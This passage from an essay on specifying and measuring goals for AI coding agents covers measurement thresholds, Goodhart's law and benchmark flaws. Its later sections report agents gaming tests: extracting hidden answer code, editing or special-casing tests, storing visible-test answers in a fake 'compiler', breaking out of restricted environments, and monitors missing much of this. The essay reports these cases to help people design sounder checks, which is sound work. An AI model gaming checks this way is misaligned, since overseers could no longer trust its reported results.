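| Verifier | Verification surface | Stated check | Meter |
| Constraints | Constraints | Constraints | Separate requirements |
| Scope | Boundaries | None | None |
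| Budget | Separate from the six parts | Optional turn or time clause | Separate resource requirement |
| Choosing the next attempt | Iteration policy | None | None |
| Blocked work | Blocked stop condition | None | None |

The gaps reflect what each template is for. Gilb wrote for teams of people, who can be expected to ask for help when stuck and seldom need a list of permitted files. Anthropic's template is the quickest to fill in, and its 4,000-character limit is ample for a goal like the one above. Neither company's template includes a baseline, which is odd for products meant for work such as performance tuning.

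Planguage also usefully adds a second threshold, for the minimum acceptable result. *What's Wrong With Agile Methods*, by Gilb and Brodie, describes its use at FIRM, a Norwegian company that made survey software called Confirmit. Setting up a typical market research report took 65 minutes, and FIRM set the Tolerable level at 35 minutes and the Goal at 25. A change that took four days of work brought the time down to 27 minutes, 95% of the planned reduction. The second threshold let FIRM see that this result was acceptable and close to the target, when the Goal alone would have marked it as a failure. A few more hours of work brought the time to 20 minutes. The figures came from internal tests and customer feedback rather than a large survey, and Gilb had taught the company the method, so they illustrate the idea better than they prove its value.

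A second threshold also helps when several goals compete. Gilb advises getting every critical value to its Tolerable level before pushing any of them further. If the shop set 150 ms as Tolerable for latency, an agent that reached 140 ms could work on reducing an intolerable error rate before trying to cut the last 20 ms.

An agent can help write its own goal, but a draft can fill in every field of a template and still be flawed. *Using AI for Better Requirements* (Gilb, 2024) shows a language model's draft of a security requirement for a British health system. The draft has a Scale (the share of patient records protected to the health service's standards), a Meter (an annual audit), a Past level of 98% for 2023, and Tolerable and Goal levels of 100%. The 98% did not come from the request, so a principal would need to check it against real records before using it as a baseline. Setting Tolerable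 equal to Goal also makes one of the two thresholds redundant. OpenAI suggests letting Codex draft the goal and then having the user review and tighten it before the work starts. For a baseline, the review should include running the measurement.

### Work without a natural number

Many outcomes, such as a well-written help page, have no obvious quantity to measure. The usual solution is a rubric, a list of items that a judge can mark as pass or fail. For example, OpenAI rewrites "Write docs for this feature" as a goal to produce a page that explains the lifecycle of a goal in Codex, lists the commands and gives two examples. The page must also build without errors, and every command on it must match how the program behaves.

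A program can check the last two conditions and count the examples. "Explains the life of a goal" is still vague, so the writer should split it further. According to OpenAI, a goal in Codex can be active, paused, complete or limited by its budget. One item could require the page to name all four states, and another could require it to explain how a goal enters each one. Two readers should then agree on almost every page. A page can still pass every item and be tedious to read, so the writer can leave a person to judge that.

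The principal also has to decide how the items combine. If passing four items out of five is enough, a page that doesn't build can still pass. It is safer to make some items compulsory and score only the rest.

Research is harder, because the principal may not know whether the desired result is possible. OpenAI uses the example of reproducing a paper, *Deep Hedging*, by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood. The paper examines whether a neural network can learn to hedge (trade to offset the risk of another investment) as well as standard mathematical models. A goal of just reproducing the paper wouldn't specify which results matter or what to do if some of the material is unpublished. OpenAI's better version has Codex attempt every headline result, then report separately what it reproduced, what it only approximated, what it couldn't replay exactly, and what remains uncertain.

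Codex rebuilt the pricing and hedging calculations and trained new networks for the main experiments. It couldn't replay the original experiments exactly because the paper doesn't provide the random seeds, simulated training data or saved networks. OpenAI therefore calls the result a partial and approximate reproduction. It illustrates the report with a ledger that gives the method, evidence, status and remaining uncertainty for each claim. One entry, on hedging without transaction costs, has the status "Close approximate reproduction".

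"Close" has the same trouble as "quick". OpenAI recommends defining, before the investigation begins, what counts as exact reproduction, partial reconstruction, proxy support and a blocked claim, but leaves the definitions to the user. A principal could write them like this:

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact reproduction | The original inputs and settings give the published figure to its last printed digit |
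| Partial reconstruction | A rebuilt or retrained version comes within 2% of the published figure |
| Proxy support | A related check agrees with the claim, such as a curve of the same shape |
| Blocked | The agent names the missing material and shows where it looked |
| Contradicted | A working rebuild misses the published figure by more than 2% |

The last row is an addition to OpenAI's categories, which have no obvious place for a claim that turns out to be wrong. Without that row, an agent might file a contradiction under "remaining uncertainty". The 2% figure is arbitrary and should depend on how much results vary when the same network is retrained.

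Once the grades are defined, the goal can be to grade every headline claim and attach the evidence. The agent can then finish the work whether or not the paper's claims can be reproduced. OpenAI's wording calls for the "strongest" reproduction the materials allow, but nobody can confirm that a stronger one was impossible. Grading each claim avoids this problem. The condition for "blocked" must be defined with particular care because it is the easiest grade to award, and an agent could otherwise complete the whole audit by declaring everything unavailable.

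### How wide to make the target

A goal can be measurable and still be too broad or too narrow for an agent to pursue well. In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (July 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes its attempts to set goals of the right scope. Patch the Planet is the firm's joint project with OpenAI to find and fix faults in open-source software. The firm's engineers used Codex goals on heavily checked programs such as the Rust programming language and the compression library zlib.

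One of the worst goals they saw was "find bugs in [X]". It didn't define when the work was done, so Codex kept running and found faults with no practical importance. A very exact goal also failed: when the engineers gave Codex the precise root cause of a known fault and asked for variants, it found none. When they cut the description to one sentence about the type of fault, it found many, and they reported nine. The software already included fixes for three of those when the firm wrote its account.

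The engineers also tried combining two outcomes, finding faults and covering as much of the code as possible. Codex consistently did one of them much better than the other. On zlib, it first kept returning to the same part of the code. After the engineers added coverage requirements, it focused on coverage and did worse at searching for faults. They had more success when Codex first picked the five most promising areas and a separate session then searched each one, with one more session that could search anywhere.

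This is practitioner testimony from Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in the project. Trail of Bits doesn't report a controlled comparison, and its cases could have other explanations. The exact root cause may have had no variants, whereas a one-sentence description covers more faults and so has more chances to succeed. Six sessions also search more than one does, regardless of how their goals are worded.

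The advice about separate outcomes still makes sense, and it doesn't conflict with the checkout goal, which has one quantity to improve and a set of already passing tests that the agent only has to avoid breaking. Coverage was a second quantity to raise, and the engineers hadn't said how much coverage was worth one fault. If a principal wants two improvements from one agent, giving each its own threshold would at least settle when the agent should stop working on it.

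The firm's engineers also have a riskier habit of treating "no bugs found" as an intermediate result. Codex sometimes returned with that answer, so they write goals that tell it to keep searching. This is reasonable for a large program that almost certainly contains faults. But if a program had none, the agent could never finish, and only a budget would end the search.

### Experiments on specification detail

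Researchers have begun to test how much the wording of a task affects the result, mostly in programming. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked 72 people with training in requirements engineering to write a small program with ChatGPT-4o. One of the two tasks was to suggest free times for a meeting. A third of the participants prompted the model as they liked. Another third first filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a fuller template that included invariants (properties that must always hold), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. The researchers then ran each program through 33 tests that the participants hadn't seen.

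| Group | Average tests failed, out of 33 | Invariant tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 21.5 | 93% |
| Light template | 19.7 | 85% |
| Fuller template | 11.4 | 31% |

The light template reduced failures by less than a tenth, and the fuller one nearly halved them. Even so, only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The difference between the groups was large in a simple comparison, but in an adjusted model it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. ChatGPT-4o is also well behind current models, which may fill more of the gaps correctly on their own.

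The experiment can't show whether the fuller template helped the model or the people using it. The hidden tests included plausible rules that the task description never mentioned, and people who have to list edge cases are more likely to think of those rules. Participants who copied more of their specification into their prompts had fewer failures, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This may not matter much to a principal, since writing the list is useful either way.

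Participants without a template overestimated the share of tests their program would pass by about 23 percentage points. Those with the fuller template underestimated it by about 22. Onagh and Nayebi call this better calibration, but the average error was about as large, though more cautious.

In their results, programs whose specifications included acceptance criteria did worse, which seems to count against using them. Their suggested explanation is that harder specifications include such criteria more often. A simpler explanation is that the light template, as printed, has a space for acceptance criteria and the fuller one doesn't, so most people who wrote criteria were in the group whose programs failed more tests.

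Smékal's experiment supports acceptance criteria, at least in concrete form. Smékal gave a model called Kimi K3 five real programming tasks and removed sections from a full specification one at a time. The acceptance scenarios were specific cases, for example that a column of data with a certain number format must keep it after an operation. Without these scenarios, the agent needed about 7% more turns. Removing the success criteria, which stated the same requirement in general prose, made no measurable difference. At the lowest of three reasoning settings, the raw output of the failing tests was the cheapest description on four of the five tasks.

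Cutting the whole specification to a short statement of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 13% to 115% on individual tasks. The agent solved the tasks about as often as before, but it had solved four of the five at least 98% of the time, so longer descriptions had little room to improve its success rate. The average cost increase is also imprecise, with a 90% interval from 5% to 59%.

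On other tasks, missing detail did lower the success rate. *The Specification Gap* (2026) tested 51 programming tasks at four levels of detail, and pass rates fell steadily as detail was removed. With the fullest specification, a single agent passed 88.6% of the tests, while agents splitting the work passed 58.2%, so a detailed specification didn't make up for the difficulty of coordinating.

Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), bug fixes made up 11.8% of the changes in the projects with the best specifications and 20.4% in those with the worst. Careful teams probably write better specifications and better code, so the specifications may not have caused the difference.

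More text isn't always better, either. Smékal cites one study in which removing detail sometimes improved the code because the original wording was misleading, and another in which ready-made instruction documents could raise costs without improving performance. A principal with limited time should therefore spend it on the rules that must never be broken and a few exact cases that must pass. For the checkout service, "each order must lead to exactly one charge" is probably more useful than another paragraph about why speed matters to customers.

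## Checking that the measure stands for what is wanted

The checkout goal now has a baseline, a threshold and a verifier, and engineers who ran the benchmark would agree on whether the service had met it. But the benchmark could still measure the wrong thing. Suppose every test order contains one item, while real customers usually buy ten. An agent could get the benchmark under 120 ms by speeding up only small orders, and most customers would wait as long as before.

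Psychologists use the term construct validity for the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to stand for. They need the term because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so a test score has to stand in for them as a proxy. A high kappa doesn't guarantee construct validity, because raters can agree on a wrong answer, just as a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high gives everyone the same error.

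A proxy may leave out part of what the principal wants, so that bad work passes, as with the one-item benchmark. It may also require something the principal doesn't care about, so that good work fails, as when a test requires one exact error message although any clear message would do. Making a test stricter to reduce the first error can easily increase the second, so both are worth counting.

### Goodhart's law

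A proxy that has tracked the goal well may stop doing so once someone tries to raise the proxy's value. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern's better-known version, from 1997, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

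*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between measure and goal can break. The table gives a general example of each and one for the support desk.

| Variant | What breaks the link | General example | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly error | The tallest recruits are not the best basketball players | The reply template with the best week was partly lucky |
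| Extremal | The relationship fails at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit | Cutting the wait from eight hours to four helps, but cutting it to one second leaves no time to look up the order |
| Causal | Someone moves the measure by a route that bypasses the goal | A teacher raises grades without teaching anything | Automatic acknowledgements count as answers |
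| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim exploits the measure | In a possibly legendary story, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | A contractor paid per fast answer submits easy tickets of its own |

The distinction is useful because the problems need different fixes. More measurements reduce the regressional error but do nothing about automatic acknowledgements, which need a better definition of "answered". The categories overlap, though. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the cobra breeders as a case of causal manipulation by someone other than the person who chose the measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category, and that the regressional case doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection seems historically fair, since measurement error inflates the best scores even if nobody reacts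 to the measure. But the regressional error is the one whose size a principal can calculate.

### How much of a high score is error

Suppose a team tries many small changes to the checkout service and measures how much time each one saves compared with the average change. Let V be a change's true saving, E the measurement error, and U = V + E the saving measured on the benchmark. Assume that V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero.

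If the benchmark reports u, then a true saving of v requires an error of exactly u − v. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−v² / (2 × var(V))) × exp(−(u − v)² / (2 × var(E)))

The combined exponent is quadratic in v, so the possible true savings also form a bell curve, with its mean at the peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives v / var(V) = (u − v) / var(E), and solving for v gives

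expected V given u = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

If the true savings and the errors both have a standard deviation of 10 ms, each variance is 100 and the fraction is one half. If a change appears to save 30 ms more than average, we should expect 15 ms of that to be real and 15 ms to be error.

Averaging ten runs with independent errors cuts the error variance from 100 to 10. The fraction becomes 100/110, and the same 30 ms now implies a true saving of about 27 ms. Averaging can therefore alter which change looks best. A change that averaged a 20 ms saving over ten runs has an expected saving of about 18 ms, more than the 15 ms expected from a change that saved 30 ms in a single run. When the team has measured all the changes equally well, the one with the largest measured saving is still the best choice, and only the estimate of its benefit is too high. Rerunning that change corrects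 the estimate, because nobody selected the new run for its good result.

This may be less benign than it looks under a bell curve, where very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that a fault in the benchmark occasionally records a failed request as taking 0 ms. Among thousands of attempted changes, the top-ranked ones may be those that trigger the fault. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

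*When is Goodhart catastrophic* considers errors that are independent of the true value. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields work no better than average. If the errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, harder selection keeps improving the true value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied the analysis to training language models on human feedback. A reviewer of the original post objected that independence is implausible, because proxies usually fail in particular circumstances rather than at random. The checkout fault supports this objection, since changes that make requests fail would produce both the worst service and the best scores. The formula therefore works well for timing noise but poorly for a benchmark with a flaw like this.

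### Tests that pass work people would reject

Software tests are the most common proxy for the quality of coding agents' work. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, gives an agent a description of a bug and runs tests on its fix. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on whether the maintainers of such projects would accept the fixes.

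Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes). The requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 faults in the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest repositories. The maintainers knew that some requests came from people and some from AI, but not which.

METR also included 47 human-written repairs as a control. The projects had already accepted all of them, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

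Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejections concerned style, such as wordy code that ignored the project's standards. Others were more serious, because the repair broke something else or didn't fix the reported fault.

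METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Human developers normally revise their code after a reviewer comments on it, and agents might do much better if they could do the same or had better prompts. METR therefore claims only that a simple reading of the test scores overstates the agents' usefulness, not that they were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human repairs. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has since been overtaken by several generations of models, so the exact gap may not apply to current agents.

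Dividing by 68% also assumes that the noise that led maintainers to reject good human work affects agents' work at the same rate. The adjustment is reasonable, but if experienced maintainers turn down about a third of the repairs their own projects once accepted, one person's rejection is weak evidence about any single repair.

An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update*, shows what tests leave out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the results, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. A principal who wants software that others can maintain needs both, but it's hard to write a program that judges whether documentation is good.

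### Tests that reject good work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found many errors in the opposite direction. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one independently. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

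- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. A working repair that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
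- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other problems.

OpenAI audited only the problems most likely to be flawed and found about 82 bad ones, or 16% of the full benchmark, so the audit doesn't show that most of the benchmark was broken.

These findings raise doubts about an assumption in METR's study, which counted every repair that failed the tests as one the maintainers would also have rejected. METR checked this on a small sample and found wrongly rejected repairs for only one fault in 27. OpenAI's higher rate partly reflects its choice of problems, but it suggests that METR's correction may be too small. If so, the 24-point gap is somewhat overstated. This doesn't affect the finding that maintainers would reject half of the passing repairs, because that finding leaves out repairs that failed the tests.

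A model can also pass by remembering a problem from training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some of the problems, which shows that those problems were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and in its recorded reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

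OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. The audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. An agent-assisted review judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. People looked only at flagged tasks, so the audit could have missed flaws in the others.

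Some tests in SWE-bench Pro demanded unstated details, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers found this second problem, low coverage, in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the share that the agent-assisted review found. The best pass rate had by then reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, at least 10% of all tasks must have been both broken and passed. Some of those passes may reflect good work on a task with a minor flaw, but others could come from weak tests, memory or a lucky guess.

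### Deciding what counts as cheating

A success rule also has to say how to score a run that reaches the threshold by a forbidden route. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

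| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the suspect runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those runs as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the tasks honestly.

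METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. The checkout goal needs a similar clause, written before the work starts. For example, a result could count as a failure if the service recognises test orders and treats them differently, even if latency is below 120 ms.

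The clause should also distinguish looking for a shortcut from submitting work that uses one. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long programming tasks, used a model to help rate 1,300 runs on a scale from 0 to 1. Honest engineering scored about 0, and a first suspicious act, such as probing the verifier, scored about 0.3. A deliberate bypass in the submitted work scored 0.85 or more. If a probe led nowhere, a principal might accept the work but would still want to know about the probe.

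A measure that defines cheating too broadly can count honest work as cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks and counted certain patterns of behaviour as reward hacking, or gaming the score. In one task, every model matched the same pattern because it inspected the build configuration. But the task was to repair a build failure, so the inspection is better read as ordinary engineering.

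### How often agents game their tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests altered to contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by violating the task description. With a single expected value changed in each task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks involving realistic faults spread across several files, but only 2.9% of the short, self-contained programming problems.

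The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Both the loose and the strict instructions forbade changing the tests, but the strict ones also told the model to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the description. On another version of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loose instructions and 1% under the strict ones. On the realistic faults, giving models a way to stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. This is good evidence that any goal should include what the system should do when it is blocked.

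Newer models still game tests in some settings. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine current agents hard tasks in ten categories. Most of the tasks included a planted opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing another candidate's answer. The agents' overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% to 77.9%. The table shows five of the agents.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software engineering | Overall |
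|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 100% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 55% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 55% | 15% | 78% |

These figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately gave them opportunities to cheat, and an attempt counts even if it fails. The differences between columns are more useful to a principal. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing repair in software engineering but tried to use a competitor's material in every knowledge-work run, so a clean record on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with one of these reminders. Phan and colleagues also warn that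 a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

Longer tasks leave more room for a gap between test scores and the real goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. On programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, a perfect visible score with complete failure on the hidden tests. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests.

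Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which seems too strong. As *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of gaming. An agent may build each feature correctly and then make honest mistakes in joining them. Weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, which is what honest mistakes would produce. The program fails its users in both cases, but warning an agent against cheating won't fix honest mistakes.

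### Checks to run before the work starts

A principal can look for many of these faults before giving an agent the goal. The easiest check is to run the verifier on work whose quality is already known. For the checkout service, the current release should fail at 180 ms, and so should a fast version that charges customers twice. The check also needs a version known to be both fast and correct, which should pass, because a verifier that rejects everything would get the first two cases right.

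For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues altered tests for realistic faults, then ran them against the original repair and an empty change. Both should have failed, so they removed the tasks where either one passed, up to 8.8% of the total. But both also fail when a test file doesn't run, so this check couldn't detect broken files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark and had to leave out 54 of 348 tasks in one version and 66 of 348 in the other because the alteration had broken the test file. Running the tests against a known cheat that should pass would have exposed the problem. Even a good set of known cases covers only the faults in a measure that someone has already thought of, and an agent may find a new one.

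Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, catch solutions built around the visible ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered performance on the ordinary tasks because agents lost useful feedback. Hidden tests can also make the too-wide error by requiring things that aren't in the goal. Each *SpecBench* task guards against one version of this with a reference program that passes both the visible and hidden tests, proving that both can be satisfied at once. Held-out tests miss whatever their writer overlooked. If the benchmark and the hidden tests both use one-item orders, neither will reveal that large orders are slow. Held-out tests also lose their value if the principal reports the hidden score after every attempt, since the agent can then adjust its work to raise that score.

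Constraints on side effects, such as the rule of one charge per order, need testing too. The principal should try to break each one, for example by sending the same order twice, to confirm that the check detects the violation. Comparing all the files before and after a trial run will reveal edits that no constraint covers, but it won't show an email sent to a customer or extra load on another team's server.

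The agent shouldn't be able to edit the verifier. The simplest way to prevent this is to run the final check from a separate copy of the tests, on a machine the agent can't reach. In *ImpossibleBench*, read-only tests worked well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by changing the test files. They did not stop a model from writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. An agent may also get around file permissions, and Phan and colleagues cite incidents in which agents broke out of their restricted environments.

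To settle whether the shop is measuring the right thing, which none of these checks can do, people need to judge a sample of work without seeing its scores. The principal then compares their judgments with the measure. The support company could take 50 old tickets, half answered within four hours and half later, and ask two supervisors which customers got real help. If the fast answers were no better, the four-hour target measures little besides speed, and the company can decide whether speed alone is worth paying for.

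Human judgment is slow and, as the 68% acceptance rate shows, inconsistent, so the sample needs more than one judge and should include some work already known to be good. A small sample can also miss rare failures. If 30 randomly chosen answers contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, because a rate that high would produce a clean sample about one time in 20. A model can read far more cases than a person can, but the monitors in *ImpossibleBench* caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on realistic faults, compared with 86% to 89% on short problems.

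## Tracking progress against a fixed measure

Even a sound measure is of limited use if the principal reads it only at the end. To find out sooner whether the agent is getting anywhere, the principal needs a series of readings taken in the same way each time. For a quantity such as latency, the simplest reading is the share of the distance covered from the baseline to the threshold:

progress = (baseline − current value) / (baseline − threshold)

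At 135 ms, the checkout service has covered (180 − 135) / (180 − 120) = 75% of the distance to its target. At 190 ms the figure is −17%, and the principal should see the negative number, because rounding it up to zero would hide that the agent had made checkout slower. The percentage doesn't measure how much work remains. Agents tend to find the obvious savings first, so if the first 45 ms took ten turns, the last 15 ms could easily take another twenty.

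When the work consists of many similar pieces, progress can be measured as the share of valid pieces finished. If the support agent has properly answered 300 of the 400 old tickets, it has done 75% of the backlog. But if it sets aside 50 awkward tickets and divides by 350, the figure rises to 86% even though no more customers have received a reply. The principal should therefore fix the list at the start and count exclusions separately.

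A measure also needs a rule for test items that fail for outside reasons. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives results from a test of very hard mathematics problems. Grok 4 scored 2% on 48 problems, but connection errors affected eight of them, and Epoch's rule was generally to mark such problems incorrect. If the model had solved all eight, its score could have been as high as 19%.

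### Checkpoints and partial credit

Some work has neither a natural quantity nor equal pieces. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, set agents 46 long tasks at a computer's command line, such as repairing a program that detects extreme events in climate data. They split each task into subtasks with their own checks. When a run ends, a program inspects the files, outputs and test results, gives each subtask k a score rₖ from 0 to 1, and computes a weighted average:

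R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

The weights wₖ are equal by default, though the researchers sometimes give the final goal more weight. Some checks are all or nothing, such as whether a service responds. Others give partial credit, which may fall steadily the further a result is from the correct figure. An agent that completes three of four equally weighted subtasks and half of the fourth scores 0.875.

Li and colleagues tested 17 models and counted a score of at least 0.95 as a pass. Of the 782 runs, 50 passed and 241 scored below 0.05. Binary scoring would treat those 241 the same as the other 491 failed runs, many of which achieved a good deal. Kimi K2.6, for example, passed no tasks but scored at least 0.75 on five. A developer choosing between two models that both fail every task would want to know about this partial progress, as would a principal deciding whether to pay for another day's work.

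Partial credit can also make unfinished work look better than it is. Grok 4.5, the best model tested, averaged 0.51 but passed only 13 of the 46 tasks. It got a perfect score on only nine, so four of its passes were incomplete. If a task has 20 equally weighted checks, a run can fail any one of them and still score 0.95. For the checkout service, the failed check might be the rule against charging a customer twice.

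The choice of checkpoints matters too. A principal could divide the latency goal into running the benchmark, finding the slow step, writing a fix, keeping the tests passing and getting below 120 ms. If these have equal weights, an agent could earn 0.8 without making checkout fast enough, and might earn it without making checkout any faster if the fix didn't work.

A high partial score also doesn't show how much work remains, because the last check may be the hardest. It seems best to report both a partial score, used to direct the work, and a pass-or-fail verdict, used to decide whether to accept it. Li and colleagues graded each run once, at the end. A principal who wants a series of scores would have to save copies of the work at intervals and run the same grader on each. Since the grader inspects the current state of the work, the score can fall when an agent breaks something it had already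 fixed.

### Why activity is a poor substitute

Turn and token counts rise throughout a run, even if the agent is making no progress. They are easier to collect than results, and a dashboard may show them by default. The results from Li and colleagues show that these counts are also of little use for comparing models. An episode is one round of interaction with the command line, and the last column is the estimated cost of all 46 tasks divided by the number passed.

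| Model | Tokens per task | Episodes per task | Tasks passed | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8.9 million | 197 | 13 | $39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 million | 208 | 7 | $138 |
| Hy3 | 25.3 million | 435 | 1 | $167 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.9 million | 302 | 1 | $1,185 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.0 million | 331 | 0 | No passes |

Hy3 used the most tokens and episodes of any model and passed one task. Comparing runs of a single model given more or less time on the same task might well show that extra work helps. Activity counts are still needed for the budget, and they are more informative when divided by finished work. Hy3 was the cheapest model per attempt, at $3.62, but its cost per success was over four times that of Grok 4.5.

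### Readings with noise

The goal is a latency under 120 ms. Suppose the agent's latest version has a measured latency of 118 ms with a standard error of 4 ms, meaning that repeated measurements would typically fall roughly 4 ms from the true value. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 110 to 126 ms, so the true latency may be above the threshold even though the reading is below it.

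More measurements would narrow the interval, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. To bring the upper end just below 120 ms, 1.96 standard errors must be less than 2 ms, so the standard error must fall from 4 ms to about 1.02 ms. The team therefore needs (4 / 1.02)² ≈ 15.4 times as many measurements, or roughly sixteen times. If the first reading came from ten runs, that means about 160, assuming the estimate stays near 118 ms.

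A team that only wants to rule out latency above 120 ms can use a one-sided 95% limit, which extends 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, and would need about eleven times as many measurements. Making checkout faster may take less effort than collecting them. If latency were 110 ms, the original ten runs would put the upper end of the two-sided interval at about 118 ms.

These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If the test machine is busy all afternoon, 160 runs that afternoon share the same delay, and their average will be precise but too high. Spreading the runs over several days would help.

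Noise also affects comparisons between readings. If latency goes from 180 ms to 170 ms and each figure has a standard error of 4 ms, the difference has a standard error of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 ms. The 95% interval for the improvement then runs from about −1 to 21 ms, so the agent may not have reduced latency at all.

An agent that measures after every change and stops at the first good reading is even more likely to appear to meet the goal by chance. With a true latency of 122 ms and normally distributed errors, one reading has about a 31% chance of falling below 120 ms. Over five changes that don't affect latency, the chance that at least one reading falls below 120 ms is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. A fresh set of runs on the version that seemed to succeed would remove this advantage, provided the team accepts the new result even if it is worse. The goal should also state in advance whether the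 reading itself or the upper end of its interval has to be below 120 ms.

### Goals that must keep holding

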